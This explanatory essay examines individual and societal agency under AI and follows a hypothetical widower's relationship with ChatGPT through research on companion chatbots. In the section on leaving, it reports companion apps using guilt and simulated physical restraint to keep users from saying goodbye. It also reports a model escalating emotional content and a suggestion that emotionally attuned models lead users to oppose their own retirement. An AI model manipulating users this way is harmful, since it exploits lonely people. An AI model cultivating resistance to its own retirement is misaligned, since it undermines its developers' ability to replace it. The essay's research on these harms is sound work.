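# Individual and societal human agency under advanced AI

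## What agency means for a person and for a society

Human agency is the capacity of people to act on purposes of their own. Philosophers and psychologists have mostly studied it in individuals, asking what makes a wish or an action a person's own. Political theorists have asked what a people needs to govern itself. Advanced AI bears on both questions. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) reports that chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini had billions of monthly users between them by late 2025. The same systems that help one person decide whether to leave a job also draft memos for firms and ministries.

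The phrase "human agency" can refer to either of two capacities. *Individual agency* is a person's capacity to set goals, to endorse on reflection the preferences they act on, and to revise both. *Societal agency* is a society's capacity to decide together how to use its institutions and resources, to make the decision hold, and to reverse it. Either can grow or shrink without the other changing. A person may hand most of her daily choices to an AI assistant while her country keeps control of its laws and land, or she may use AI to live exactly as she likes under a government that no longer needs anyone's consent. *Disempowerment* is a loss of one or the other, so the term is unclear unless a writer specifies which.

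The terms "individual agency" and "societal agency" apply to cases as different as a friendship with a chatbot, the laws that limit such friendships, a planning dispute over a data centre, and an election whose voters consult the same few AI models. Both terms predate all of these cases.

### Wanting, and wanting to want

Philosophers commonly define agency as the capacity to act intentionally, a definition that *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) takes from the philosopher Markus Schlosser. This definition is broad enough to include a toddler reaching for a biscuit. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) divide agency into seven capacities: representing the world and oneself, having goals, assigning expected value to options, choosing among them, planning and monitoring one's progress, learning from results, and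 doing all of this more or less without outside control. Each capacity comes in degrees, so every agent has a profile of higher and lower levels across the seven. Chai and Railton attribute a low profile even to a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts up when the floor gets dusty.

They point to the source of end goals as one difference between people and today's AI systems. A passenger gives a driverless taxi its destination, and the taxi works out the route. Humans, like other animals, also form and change their own end goals.

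Agency takes more than setting goals. A person can form a goal, plan for it and reach it while wishing the whole time that they did not have it. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt built a theory of the person on that possibility in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). For example, a nurse lying in bed with her phone after a late shift may want both to keep scrolling and to sleep. Those two desires are on the same level. She may also want not to be someone whom the phone keeps awake. Frankfurt called this kind of desire about a desire a *second-order desire*. If she wants her desire for sleep to be the one that moves her, she has a *second-order volition*, and Frankfurt thought that having such volitions is what makes a creature a person. If she has that volition and still scrolls until two in the morning, she acts intentionally but against her own will.

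Her flatmate also scrolls until two and is happy to be that sort of man, so he endorses the desire he acts on. A small child with a tablet has no view on which of his desires should win, and Frankfurt calls such a creature a *wanton*. All three would have the same recorded hours of screen time. Endorsement is a person's approval, on reflection, of a preference they find themselves having. It can't be seen in behaviour alone, which is a problem for any study of AI use that has only usage logs.

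Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) raised an objection that Frankfurt's account has faced ever since. The nurse's wish to be a better sleeper is itself only a desire, so the account must explain why it is more her own than the desire to scroll. If a third-order desire has to back it, that desire needs a fourth-order one, and the series never ends. Stopping at the second order looks arbitrary, since a desire gains no authority from being about another desire. She may have merely picked up the wish from a magazine article on sleep hygiene, and it may be no more hers than the desire to scroll.

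Frankfurt gave three explanations of why a person need not keep endorsing her desires at ever higher levels. In 1971 he wrote that she can commit herself to a desire so decisively that questions about higher levels no longer arise. In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987) he compared her to someone checking a sum, who could go on checking forever but can stop, without being arbitrary, once he is satisfied that the answer is right. He later defined endorsement as satisfaction, meaning that the person has no wish to change how her desires stand. Watson dropped the levels and instead contrasted what people want with what they judge worth wanting.

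The comparison with the sum seems to stop the infinite series, but it answers the charge of arbitrariness less well. Someone checking a sum is looking for a right answer, whereas people can become satisfied with their own desires for any reason, including tiredness or skilful persuasion. This weakness matters for AI because a system that talks with somebody every day could in principle shape both a wish and the person's approval of it.

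### Where a preference came from

Later authors therefore added a *historical condition*, under which autonomy depends on how a preference arose as well as on what the person now thinks of it. In *Autonomous Agents*, Alfred Mele (1995) argued for this with the example of two philosophers at the same university. Ann works extremely hard and has come to value that life over many years, by her own judgment. Beth is just as gifted but more easy-going, and the dean wants her to publish more. He hires brainwashers who, overnight and without her knowledge, give Beth a set of values just like Ann's. Beth wakes up, reflects, and approves of her new devotion to work without reservation. On Frankfurt's account, the two women are equally autonomous. Mele thought they clearly are not, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacity to control her own mental life.

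In *Autonomy and Personal History*, John Christman (1991) argued that whether a desire is a person's own depends mainly on her attitude to how it developed. Roughly, the desire is her own if she did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had she attended. Her reflection must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception, and nothing may be suppressing it.

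In a milder case than Beth's, a student wholeheartedly wants to become a lawyer. At twenty-two he learns that his father had for years asked family friends to praise the student's arguments and say nothing about his drawings. He may laugh and carry on, in which case the preference is still his. Or he may feel tricked and find the ambition gone by the end of the week. In both versions, he had the same ambition and approved of it just as much the day before he found out, so the difference shows only once he knows how the ambition arose.

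Frankfurt disagreed. In *Three Concepts of Free Action* (1975), he held that once a person identifies with the motives behind her action, it doesn't matter how she came to have them. He was partly right, because parents, schools and accidents form everyone's character, and nobody picks them in advance. If agency required a history free of outside causes, no one would have any. Christman's condition avoids this problem because it depends on whether a person would repudiate the process that formed her motives, not on whether she chose it. Few people, for example, resent the way they learned their native language, though none of them chose it.

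But the judgment a person uses to repudiate an influence has a history too, and a sufficiently thorough manipulator would produce someone who approves of the manipulation. Christman's conditions on reflection reduce this problem but do not obviously solve it. Mele's version handles Beth's case better because it does not depend on the victim's opinion. However, it requires somebody else to decide which influences bypass a person's mind and which engage it, and reasonable people disagree about that in cases such as advertising or flattery.

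This discussion yields three tests for individual agency. They are a synthesis, made so that the same questions can be asked of very different cases, and no single author proposes them as a set.

1. Can the person form goals?
2. Would they endorse the preference if they knew how it arose?
3. Can they revise it?

The endorsement test follows Christman, mainly because one can tell actual people how a preference came about and see whether they keep it. Endorsement is still the hardest of the three to measure, since most people never get that explanation. Sharma and colleagues (2026) use the term "situational disempowerment" for inaccurate beliefs, value judgments that are not one's own, and actions that do not fit one's values. This overlaps with a lack of endorsement but also includes simple error. The revision test is included because people can still approve of an arrangement after losing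 every alternative to it. A man who is content to let software plan his days, but could no longer plan one himself, passes the endorsement test and fails the revision test. All three tests are matters of degree.

### When a group decides

People seldom get what they want without help. In *Social Cognitive Theory*, the psychologist Albert Bandura (2001) distinguished three forms of agency. A tenant with a leaking roof exercises *personal agency* if she mends it herself. She exercises *proxy agency* if she induces someone with expertise or power, such as a lawyer or the landlord, to act on her behalf. Tenants exercise *collective agency* if they pool their money and knowledge and act together. Asking an AI assistant to do something most resembles proxy agency. Bandura warned that people who rely on proxies have less occasion to build their own competence, and that their security then depends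 on the proxies' skill and favour.

Bandura also held that a group's confidence in its joint powers is not the sum of its members' confidence in themselves. Eleven footballers who are each confident in their own ability can still doubt their team. He nevertheless attributed all the thinking and striving to people acting together on a shared belief, not to a separate group mind.

Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) extends agency to organised groups. Fourie's *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) sets out the definition List uses, under which an agent is anything with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on both. Firms, courts and states can meet this definition if they are organised in the right way. List means this literally, because he thinks social science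 could not otherwise make sense of their behaviour. Chai and Railton also allow that an organised group may be an agent in its own right as well as a collection of agents.

"The committee believes" cannot always be short for "most of its members believe", as the *discursive dilemma* shows. Suppose that the tenants' committee has three members, who all accept the rule that the association should sue the landlord if, and only if, he has broken the lease and the association can afford a court case.

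| | Has he broken the lease? | Can we afford a case? | Should we sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okafor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lind | Yes | No | No |
| Reyes | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A committee's majority judgments can be inconsistent even when every member reasons correctly. For example, the three members of a committee all agree that it should sue a landlord if, and only if, the landlord has broken the lease and the committee has the money. By two votes to one, they find that the landlord has broken the lease, that the money is there, and that the committee should not sue. If the committee votes on the two conditions and lets the conclusion follow, it will sue against the wishes of two of its three members. If it votes only on the conclusion, it will not sue, but it will have no coherent reason to give the tenants or anyone else who asks. If there is a third condition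 and each member doubts a different one, all three will oppose suing, yet a majority will support each condition and so commit the committee to suing.

List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that this problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments on linked questions of this kind if it accepts every combination of individually consistent views, gives all members equal weight and treats every proposition in the same way. A group that wants to stay consistent over time has to give up one of these requirements, and commonly it lets its judgments on the premises determine its conclusion. The group's judgments still depend on its members, but they need not match the members' judgments on each question.

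A society has agency, in the sense that matters here, only if its members' views influence its decisions. Group agency alone is not enough. A dictatorship can be a highly effective group agent, and a company can gather information, set goals and act on them effectively while the people who live around its factories have no say in what it does. Fourie classifies the corporation as a non-human agent because the law ascribes agency to the corporate body as well as to the people who compose it.

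The decision also has to take hold. *Formal control* is the legal right to decide a matter, and *effective control* is the practical ability to make the decision stick. A town council that bans dumping in its river has formal control. If the factory upstream keeps dumping and treats the fines as a running cost, the council's effective control is close to nil. This gives three tests for societal agency, again a synthesis and not the proposal of any one author:

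1. Do members' views shape the decision?
2. Does the decision bind the institution or the resource?
3. Can the members reverse it?

A referendum that sells a town's old forest to a logging firm may easily pass the first two tests, but it fails the reversal test once the trees are cut down. Failing that test is not always a fault, because societies sometimes give up some agency for good reasons, as people do when they marry or sign a mortgage. Constitutions deliberately make certain rights hard to repeal, and a treaty that either side could drop next week would be of little use.

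### Ten thousand and one voters

A society's agency is not the sum of its members' individual influence, so protecting each person's influence does not necessarily protect the society's. A calculation in the tradition of Lionel Penrose's 1946 work on voting power shows this.

Take 10,001 voters and one yes-or-no question, say whether the town keeps its forest, and let every voter choose at random with even odds. One particular voter decides the outcome only when the other 10,000 split exactly 5,000 to 5,000. The chance of that is the number of ways to pick 5,000 people out of 10,000, divided by the 2^10,000 possible patterns of votes:

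C(10,000, 5,000) / 2^10,000 ≈ √(2 / (π × 10,000)) ≈ 0.008

In a yes-or-no vote among 10,001 people who each choose at random, one person's vote decides the outcome about 0.8% of the time. If each person instead votes yes with a probability of 51%, that chance falls to about 0.1%, and at 55% it is practically zero. In every case, the 10,001 voters together decide the outcome.

Adding up each voter's chance of being decisive does not measure the town's control over the question, which is 100%. The sum is about 80, and a share cannot exceed 1. The sum also grows with the square root of the number of voters, from 1.5 for three voters to about 8 for 101, while the electorate's control stays at 100%. Individual voters are decisive only when the margin is a single vote, which happens about 1.6% of the time. In the other 98.4% of votes, the town still settles the question, although no individual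 could have changed the result by voting differently.

Now suppose that the forest's owner ignores the ballot. Each voter has lost only a 0.8% chance of making a difference, but the town has lost its say over what happens to the forest. A society can therefore lose its agency completely while each person in it loses very little, and a survey that asks people how much influence they have over their own lives could easily miss the loss.

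Neither kind of agency determines the other, so all four combinations occur. Suppose a member of a farming cooperative chose that life knowingly, votes on how the water is used, and could leave or campaign for new rules. She has individual agency, and her society has agency too. A prosperous subject of an absolute monarch may plan his career, reading and marriage with great independence but take no part in deciding what happens to the country's oil. Both kinds of agency are low in a village under an occupying army that runs the school and the mine.

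In the remaining combination, a society has agency but its members have little. A religious commune, for example, might have an assembly that votes on everything, controls its fields and can undo any vote it takes, but bring up its children so that they never think to doubt their calling. The assembly would pass all three societal tests, even though its members might not endorse their own votes if they knew how they had formed their opinions. Individual agency can therefore fall a long way without any visible change in how a society decides.

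### How writing on AI draws the line

Research on AI risk often treats individual and societal agency as one topic, or separates them in one place and merges them in another. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks. In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey in several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. One of the risks was "loss of human agency and autonomy". Its definition, taken from an earlier taxonomy by Slattery and colleagues, covers people delegating key decisions to AI systems and AI systems making decisions that diminish human control. The consequences it lists are personal, including "losing the ability to shape a fulfilling life trajectory, or becoming cognitively enfeebled". The taxonomy places this risk under human-computer interaction,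 next to overreliance, but places concentration of power and failures of governance under socioeconomic and environmental harms.

So the study does draw a line, but the label on one side of it promises more than the category holds. A reader who looked up "loss of human agency" to learn what experts think about societies losing control would be in the wrong row. "Power centralization" comes closer, and there the panel gave an 18% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 if nobody adds new safeguards. (Saeri and colleagues stress that such figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies.)

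The severity scale also covers societal agency better than individual agency. One of its ten areas of harm is democratic norms, whose most severe level is global democratic collapse. None is specifically for a person's loss of the capacity to direct their own life, although the area for human and civil rights may catch part of it. People can easily feel such a loss, but it is hard to measure in deaths or dollars. This may help explain why overreliance ranked eighth when experts named the risks that worried them most but twentieth when they scored severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been weighing concerns that the scale does not fully capture, though they also mention the salience of risks outside an expert's own field.

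Ghosh and colleagues argue that chatbots' design, which presents a single authoritative answer and hides the reasoning behind it, sets off a chain of effects on individuals and society. For individuals, they list the loss of cognitive skills, mental fatigue from checking answers they don't trust, changed expectations of care, and new means of harm such as deepfakes. For society, they list displaced labour, environmental damage and the concentration of power. A single definition of "user agency" covers both, namely the capacity of individuals and communities to direct their dealings with AI, judge the results, and shape the conditions under which companies develop and deploy it. A single user can do the first two, but hardly anyone can shape those conditions alone.

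Their collective list also mixes harms to many people with losses of societal agency, which the tests separate. Lost jobs and dirty air are harms of this kind, but whether they are also losses of societal agency depends on how they came about. A country that debates automation, votes for it, can enforce limits on it and could change course has kept its agency, even if it later regrets the vote. Concentration of power is different because it directly affects who decides.

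The most useful part of Ghosh and colleagues' argument is the link between the two lists. They argue that as capital and talent flow into chatbots, alternatives become harder to find, people rely on chatbots more, and the personal effects deepen. If they are right, a society that fails to steer investment narrows what its members can choose for themselves. The loop is plausible, but their evidence comes from many different studies of its separate steps, and nobody has yet measured the whole loop.

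Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis of Kulveit and colleagues (2025) that people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI replaces them there. Writers on the subject sometimes count three levels instead of two: individuals, groups, and humanity as a whole. The extra level reveals a trade-off, because a strong central authority might be the surest way to keep humans in charge of AI but might do so by disempowering the people and groups beneath it. The societal tests apply to a group such as a town as well as to humanity, as long as one specifies which society is meant to be deciding.

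### Two objections to the distinction

Some philosophers doubt that individual and societal agency can be cleanly separated. Relational theorists hold that relationships make the self, so nobody is a finished individual before becoming a member of society. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, in *The Intercepted Self*, describe the self as a continuous process involving parents, friends, language, institutions and tools, and preferences as arising from that exchange. If so, asking about a person's "own" preferences seems to assume a private core that does not exist. And since a society's schools and media help form its members, a loss of societal agency is itself a loss of individual agency.

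Much of this is true, and the historical condition allows for it. The endorsement test requires only that a person could learn where a preference came from and still stand by it, even if it came from outside. Schiller and colleagues do not want to abolish the individual. They write that a relational approach accounts for what makes individuality possible, and that the influences on a self do not all shape it in the same way. Their worry about AI assistants depends on being able to tell these influences apart. They point out that a human secretary has a position and a life of her own, whereas an AI assistant exists only in relation to its user's position and life. The assistant may anticipate what the user would have done and do it first, which they call *interception*. That is a reason to examine the relationship closely, and the three individual tests are one way to do it.

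Marina Oshana (2006) makes a stronger relational argument in *Personal Autonomy in Society*: endorsing a way of life is not enough to make a person autonomous. She considers a woman who has, on reflection, embraced a life of complete obedience to men who decide everything for her. The woman may know exactly how she came to want this and approve of every step. Oshana denies that she is autonomous, because other people hold all the power over how she lives. Christman's condition alone would probably count her as autonomous, but she fails the revision test because she could do nothing if she changed her mind. Relational theorists are therefore right that a person's capacity to revise lies partly outside her, in her income, her friends and the law. Individual and societal agency constantly depend on each other, but they remain distinct, because a person can have the first without much of the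 second, as the monarch's prosperous subject does.

Individualists object that only persons have agency and that talk of a society's agency is a figure of speech. Fourie traces the dispute. Shortly after the Second World War, when commentators were asking whether the German people were collectively responsible for its atrocities, Lewis replied that only individuals act and are responsible for what they do. Peter French later argued that a corporation's internal decision structure (its chart of offices and its rules for deciding) makes the acts of many people count as the corporation's own decision. Manuel Velasquez answered that actions always originate in members. In his view, persons have intentions in the full sense because they have conscious minds, while groups have only "as if" intentions, which we attribute to them by analogy or for legal convenience.

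Velasquez may well be right about minds, but his dispute with French, like Lewis's with his contemporaries, was largely about blame, which the societal tests do not assign. The tests concern whether residents' views shape what happens to the river, whether the factory complies, and whether the residents can change their minds. They do not require a town to be conscious, or to be guilty of anything beyond what its residents are guilty of. An individualist can accept these tests and treat "the town decided" as shorthand for many people acting under shared rules, which is roughly what Bandura thought.

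The individualist will find it harder to ignore the societal questions altogether. The tenants' committee can be bound to sue even when every member opposes suing, and nobody could tell this from the members' opinions about suing without knowing the committee's procedure. The voters can lose their forest while each of them loses next to nothing. Even if only persons matter in the end, which is a respectable view, these are facts about what persons can and cannot do together, and someone who cares about persons has as much reason as anybody to keep track of them.

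## A relationship with a companion chatbot

A companion chatbot is an AI system that a person uses as a friend, partner or confidant, whether or not its maker sold it for that purpose. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults whose demographic make-up matched the census. A third had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the past year, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT accounted for most of this use, and only 5% had used an app designed for companionship, such as Replika.

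The figures for American teenagers are higher. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) cites a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17, of whom 72% had tried an AI companion and 13% used one daily. A third had discussed something important or serious with an AI instead of a person. Surveys like these count romance, role-playing games and practice for difficult phone calls all as companion use, so they overstate how many people have anything like a relationship with a chatbot.

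Suppose that Martin, who is sixty and lost his wife the previous winter, opens ChatGPT in the spring of 2025 for help with her pension. By the autumn he talks to it every evening. Researchers have studied each stage of a relationship like his, and at every stage Martin and OpenAI each make some of the choices.

### First use and first confidences

Martin decides to open the app, what to ask, and whether to type or speak. OpenAI has already chosen which model produces the replies and how warm they are.

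In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people talk to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to type to ChatGPT, speak with it in a neutral voice mode or speak with it in a more expressive one. They also assigned each person to talk about anything they liked, a set personal topic (such as what they felt most grateful for) or a set impersonal one.

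After controlling for time of use, people who spoke to the chatbot ended the month slightly less lonely than people who typed. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, the regression coefficients were -0.04 for the neutral voice and -0.03 for the expressive one. People assigned personal topics ended lonelier than people who conversed freely (0.03) but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (-0.06). All of these effects are very small. Participants overall became less lonely and less sociable, but the study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays might explain the change, as Fang and colleagues point out.

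Participants who talked for longer each day ended the trial lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot, but they chose how long to talk. Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start, but someone whose month goes badly may both talk to ChatGPT more and end the month lonelier. The average participant spent 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the required five, so the trial is weak evidence about people who talk to a chatbot all evening.

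Kirk and colleagues tested the company's main choice, the chatbot's personality, by varying its warmth. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a pattern of numbers that makes the replies warmer when added to those lists and colder when subtracted. Multiplying the pattern by different factors gave them five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, from -1 (the most distant) through 0 (the unaltered model) to +1 (the most *relationship-seeking*). A relationship-seeking model's replies contain jokes, claims of feelings and lived experience, and increasing self-disclosure. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomized whether participants discussed emotional matters or British policy, and whether the model could draw on their earlier chats.

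Companies have been making their models warmer. Kirk and colleagues used another model to score the warmth of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model matched a setting of about 0.28 in the trial. Appeal and attachment both peaked at 0.5 and were lower at 1, apparently because many people found that setting too warm.

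A few weeks in, Martin mentions that he isn't sleeping, and the conversation turns to his wife. He chooses to tell ChatGPT this, as people readily do. Comfort with sharing personal information averaged 68 out of 100 across all conditions in Kirk and colleagues' trial. A relationship-seeking personality raised it by only 2.5 points over a distant one, while an emotional topic raised it by 6.7, and the gap between emotional and political conversations more than doubled over the month. Reliance on the AI followed the same pattern. The subject therefore seems to matter more here than the personality, although outside a trial a warm reply is one reason a pension query becomes a conversation about grief.

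Olof-Ors and Smit (2025) argue in *Simulated Affection, Engineered Trust* that companies profit from human-like design because people who feel they are in a relationship share more personal data and lose interest in regulation. Companies do have this incentive, but according to Kirk and colleagues' figures, people would confide in a cold chatbot almost as freely.

### Memory and habit

By summer, ChatGPT's replies refer to things Martin typed in May. He can turn this memory off, but OpenAI decides the default setting and what the system stores.

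Two trials suggest that memory is a minor source of people's closeness to a chatbot. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model had summaries of the earlier sessions, another group's had a profile drawn from a survey, and a control group's had neither. People's sense of closeness to the AI changed mainly with repeated exposure, whichever model they had, but personalisation affected what they disclosed and how they took advice.

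In Kirk and colleagues' longer trial, participants could easily tell whether the model had a memory, rating its memory at 84 out of 100 when it had one and 33 when it did not. Memory made almost no difference to how much they liked the model or how well they felt. It shifted their view of the model from tool towards friend by 3 points, while a relationship-seeking personality shifted it by 14. Even people whose model had no memory rated the warmer versions as more personalised. Martin could therefore feel known by a system that stores nothing about him. Neither trial ran long enough for people to build up years of shared references with the model, so memory may matter more later in a relationship.

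During their pilot, Akbulut and colleagues noticed that the model was escalating the emotional content of conversations, and they rewrote its instructions to stop this. Much therefore depends on the developer, whose decision whether to make such an edit affects all its users at once.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used it most intensively at the start later confided more and used it more for companionship. Among the 331 still using chatbots, the number whose own description of the relationship included companionship rose from 173 to 217. Martin's drift from paperwork to nightly conversation, during which nobody asks him whether he wants a companion, is thus fairly ordinary.

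### Wanting it, liking it and being better off

In a company's usage logs, Martin's nightly visits would look like a strong preference. But such logs don't distinguish what psychologists call *liking*, the pleasure a person gets from something, from *wanting*, the drive to seek it out. The two usually rise and fall together, but a gambler may want the next bet badly while enjoying it less and less.

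Kirk and colleagues measured both liking and wanting. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, but signs of wanting had grown. *Separation distress*, or sadness when conversations ended, was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and grew faster over the month. People who had used those versions were also nearly 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. In every condition, people came to feel less understood by the model. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it.

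Looking at how each person changed over time, Kirk and colleagues found that 45% came to like and want the AI more, while 23% came to want it more but like it less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a distant one, one more person ends up in the second group. When the conversations are also emotional, as Martin's are, they estimate one more for every 11 people.

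That is the best evidence so far that the two diverge, but it has a weakness. Separation distress rose mainly in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose daily access, so it may reflect sadness that a routine was ending rather than craving.

People may want and like a companion chatbot without being better off for it. Experiments suggest that companions do relieve loneliness briefly. De Freitas reviews several, including his own, in which talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube. The relief came back each day for a week but did not accumulate. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial at several universities, found that loneliness fell slightly faster over a semester among students given an AI well-being programme than in a control group (standardised effect -0.03). Some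 people report much larger benefits. In one study that De Freitas cites, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped keep them from suicide. Such self-reports are hard to check, but if even a few are accurate, they matter more than a small change in average loneliness.

Benefits are harder to find over a month. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, relationship-seeking AI had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% interval -0.05 to 0.05) or social health. People who discussed emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy. De Freitas also cites a study in which texting a randomly assigned human peer daily reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot daily, though the human pairs had met briefly beforehand.

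Trials that compare one chatbot with another cannot show the effect of having no chatbot at all. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, and blocked access to more than thirty of these assistants. Participants were randomly assigned to give them up for either two weeks or a single day. Relative to the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations and had more in-person contact with people. Some wrote that they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have put to an AI. Emotional state and general well-being did not change measurably. Participants knew which group they were in, which can affect how they report loneliness. Most also used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so the result is more about AI use replacing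 occasions for human contact than about companion chatbots.

Zhang and colleagues studied companions and found that the users who engaged with them most spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being. But 63% of the original sample had dropped out by the follow-up, and the study measured use, contact and well-being all at that point, so seeing few friends may lead people to use Character.AI rather than result from it. Martin's comfort on a given evening is probably real. Whether a year of such evenings helps him depends on what he would otherwise have done with them, and no trial has run long enough to settle that.

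### Trying to leave

One night Martin types that he is going to bed. Many companion apps respond to a goodbye by trying to keep the user talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps with 1,200 farewells. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four rounds of messages before saying goodbye. In 37% of cases, the app's reply used one of six tactics, such as guilt ("You're leaving already?"), a hint at something the user would miss, or having the character grab the user's wrist. The study did not include general assistants such as ChatGPT, so Martin's own goodbyes may meet no resistance.

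De Freitas and colleagues then tried such replies on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. The replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times, though that may still be only minutes, since people normally stop soon after saying goodbye. Curiosity and anger at being held back explained why people stayed, and enjoyment did not. The replies also made people feel manipulated and more inclined to quit the app.

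These tactics make leaving harder just when a user has decided to go, although the user can still close the app and is in that sense as free to leave as before. Someone who wants to cut down has to overcome this difficulty every night, not just once. De Freitas adds that a chatbot's simulated distress appeals to users' wish to look after others as well as to their need for comfort. On his account, the most attached users should be the most susceptible. This remains a prediction, because the experiments used members of the general public, most of whom presumably had no attachment to a chatbot.

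*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) identifies the lack of a natural endpoint as a less obvious obstacle to leaving these relationships. Friendships between people often lapse without anyone deciding to end them, such as when someone moves or changes jobs, but a companion app stays on the user's phone.

Still, 108 of the 439 people whom Zhang and colleagues reached after a year had stopped using Character.AI, and those who had come to it for companionship were no more likely to keep using it than the others. Many users, then, can still revise their choice to use a chatbot. It is unclear whether this is true of a minority like the 23% in Kirk and colleagues' trial who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

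### The retirement of GPT-4o

Martin would have lost GPT-4o twice, first in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users protested under the tag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought the old model back for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, 2026). OpenAI said that newer models now had the warmth and creative support people had asked for, that users could adjust the tone themselves, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The same announcement allowed business and education customers to keep the model in their own customised chatbots until 3 April.

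The 0.1% figure can mislead in either direction. It amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million who use ChatGPT in a day. If it is a share of all users, it also understates GPT-4o's popularity among subscribers, the only users who could choose it. But it suggests that most people who used GPT-4o when it was the default moved on without much trouble.

Users protested for different reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts, of which about 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion and 13% described dependence on it for work. Most posts fitted none of the study's categories, so attachment appeared in about two-thirds of those that fitted at least one. In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which collected comments from August, a Japanese user who had "cried all morning" asked OpenAI to let people choose the earlier model again. Users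 repeatedly demanded such a choice. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), 11% of some 57,400 classifiable posts concerned collective action and 10% concerned users' rights and the governance of AI. Posts come from people who felt strongly enough to write them, so they cannot show what the average user felt.

People have grieved over software before. When Replika's maker removed erotic role-play in 2023, users' posts became sadder. In a later survey by De Freitas and his co-authors, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, though less than a pet. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that users get no closure when such relationships end, and that no platform has designed an ending for them.

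The protesters had a kind of individual agency, since they had formed a preference and many stood by it in public. But OpenAI had both formal and effective control over the model they wanted to keep. If ChatGPT's users count as a group, the group did badly on the tests of societal agency. Its members' views shaped the decision in August, but the concession did not bind OpenAI, and in February they could not reverse the withdrawal.

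It isn't obvious that they should have been able to. A company has to be able to drop old products, and a vote among all ChatGPT users might well have gone against keeping a model that few of them used. But people who lose a vote on a bus route have at least had a say, whereas Martin had only two weeks' notice and a warmth setting on a different model.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) treats the protests as grief at losing an attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. That contrast is too sharp, since people can grieve a loss and still judge accurately what they have lost. The paper also reports another researcher's more troubling suggestion that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. If so, the model partly caused the protesters' endorsement of it.

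### When the relationship produced the approval

Under the historical condition, whether a preference is a person's own depends partly on how it formed, so sincere approval does not settle the question. Martin approves of his evenings with ChatGPT, but a year earlier he would have found them absurd, and the evenings themselves changed his mind.

The nearest idea in philosophy is the *adaptive preference*. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) illustrates it with the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox has adjusted what he wants to what he can get, without noticing. Elster contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want less, which he thought compatible with autonomy. He also proposed testing whether a person who wants to do something is free both to do it and not to do it. If so, necessity has not shaped the want.

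Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), applied the idea to women in India who had put up with violence or low pay and saw nothing wrong with it because they had never had reason to expect better. She accepted that much adaptation is harmless, and that children, for example, are right to give up wanting to fly like birds. She judged whether an adaptation was harmful by a list of things every person should be able to do, such as forming attachments to other people and planning their own life, rather than by the preference itself.

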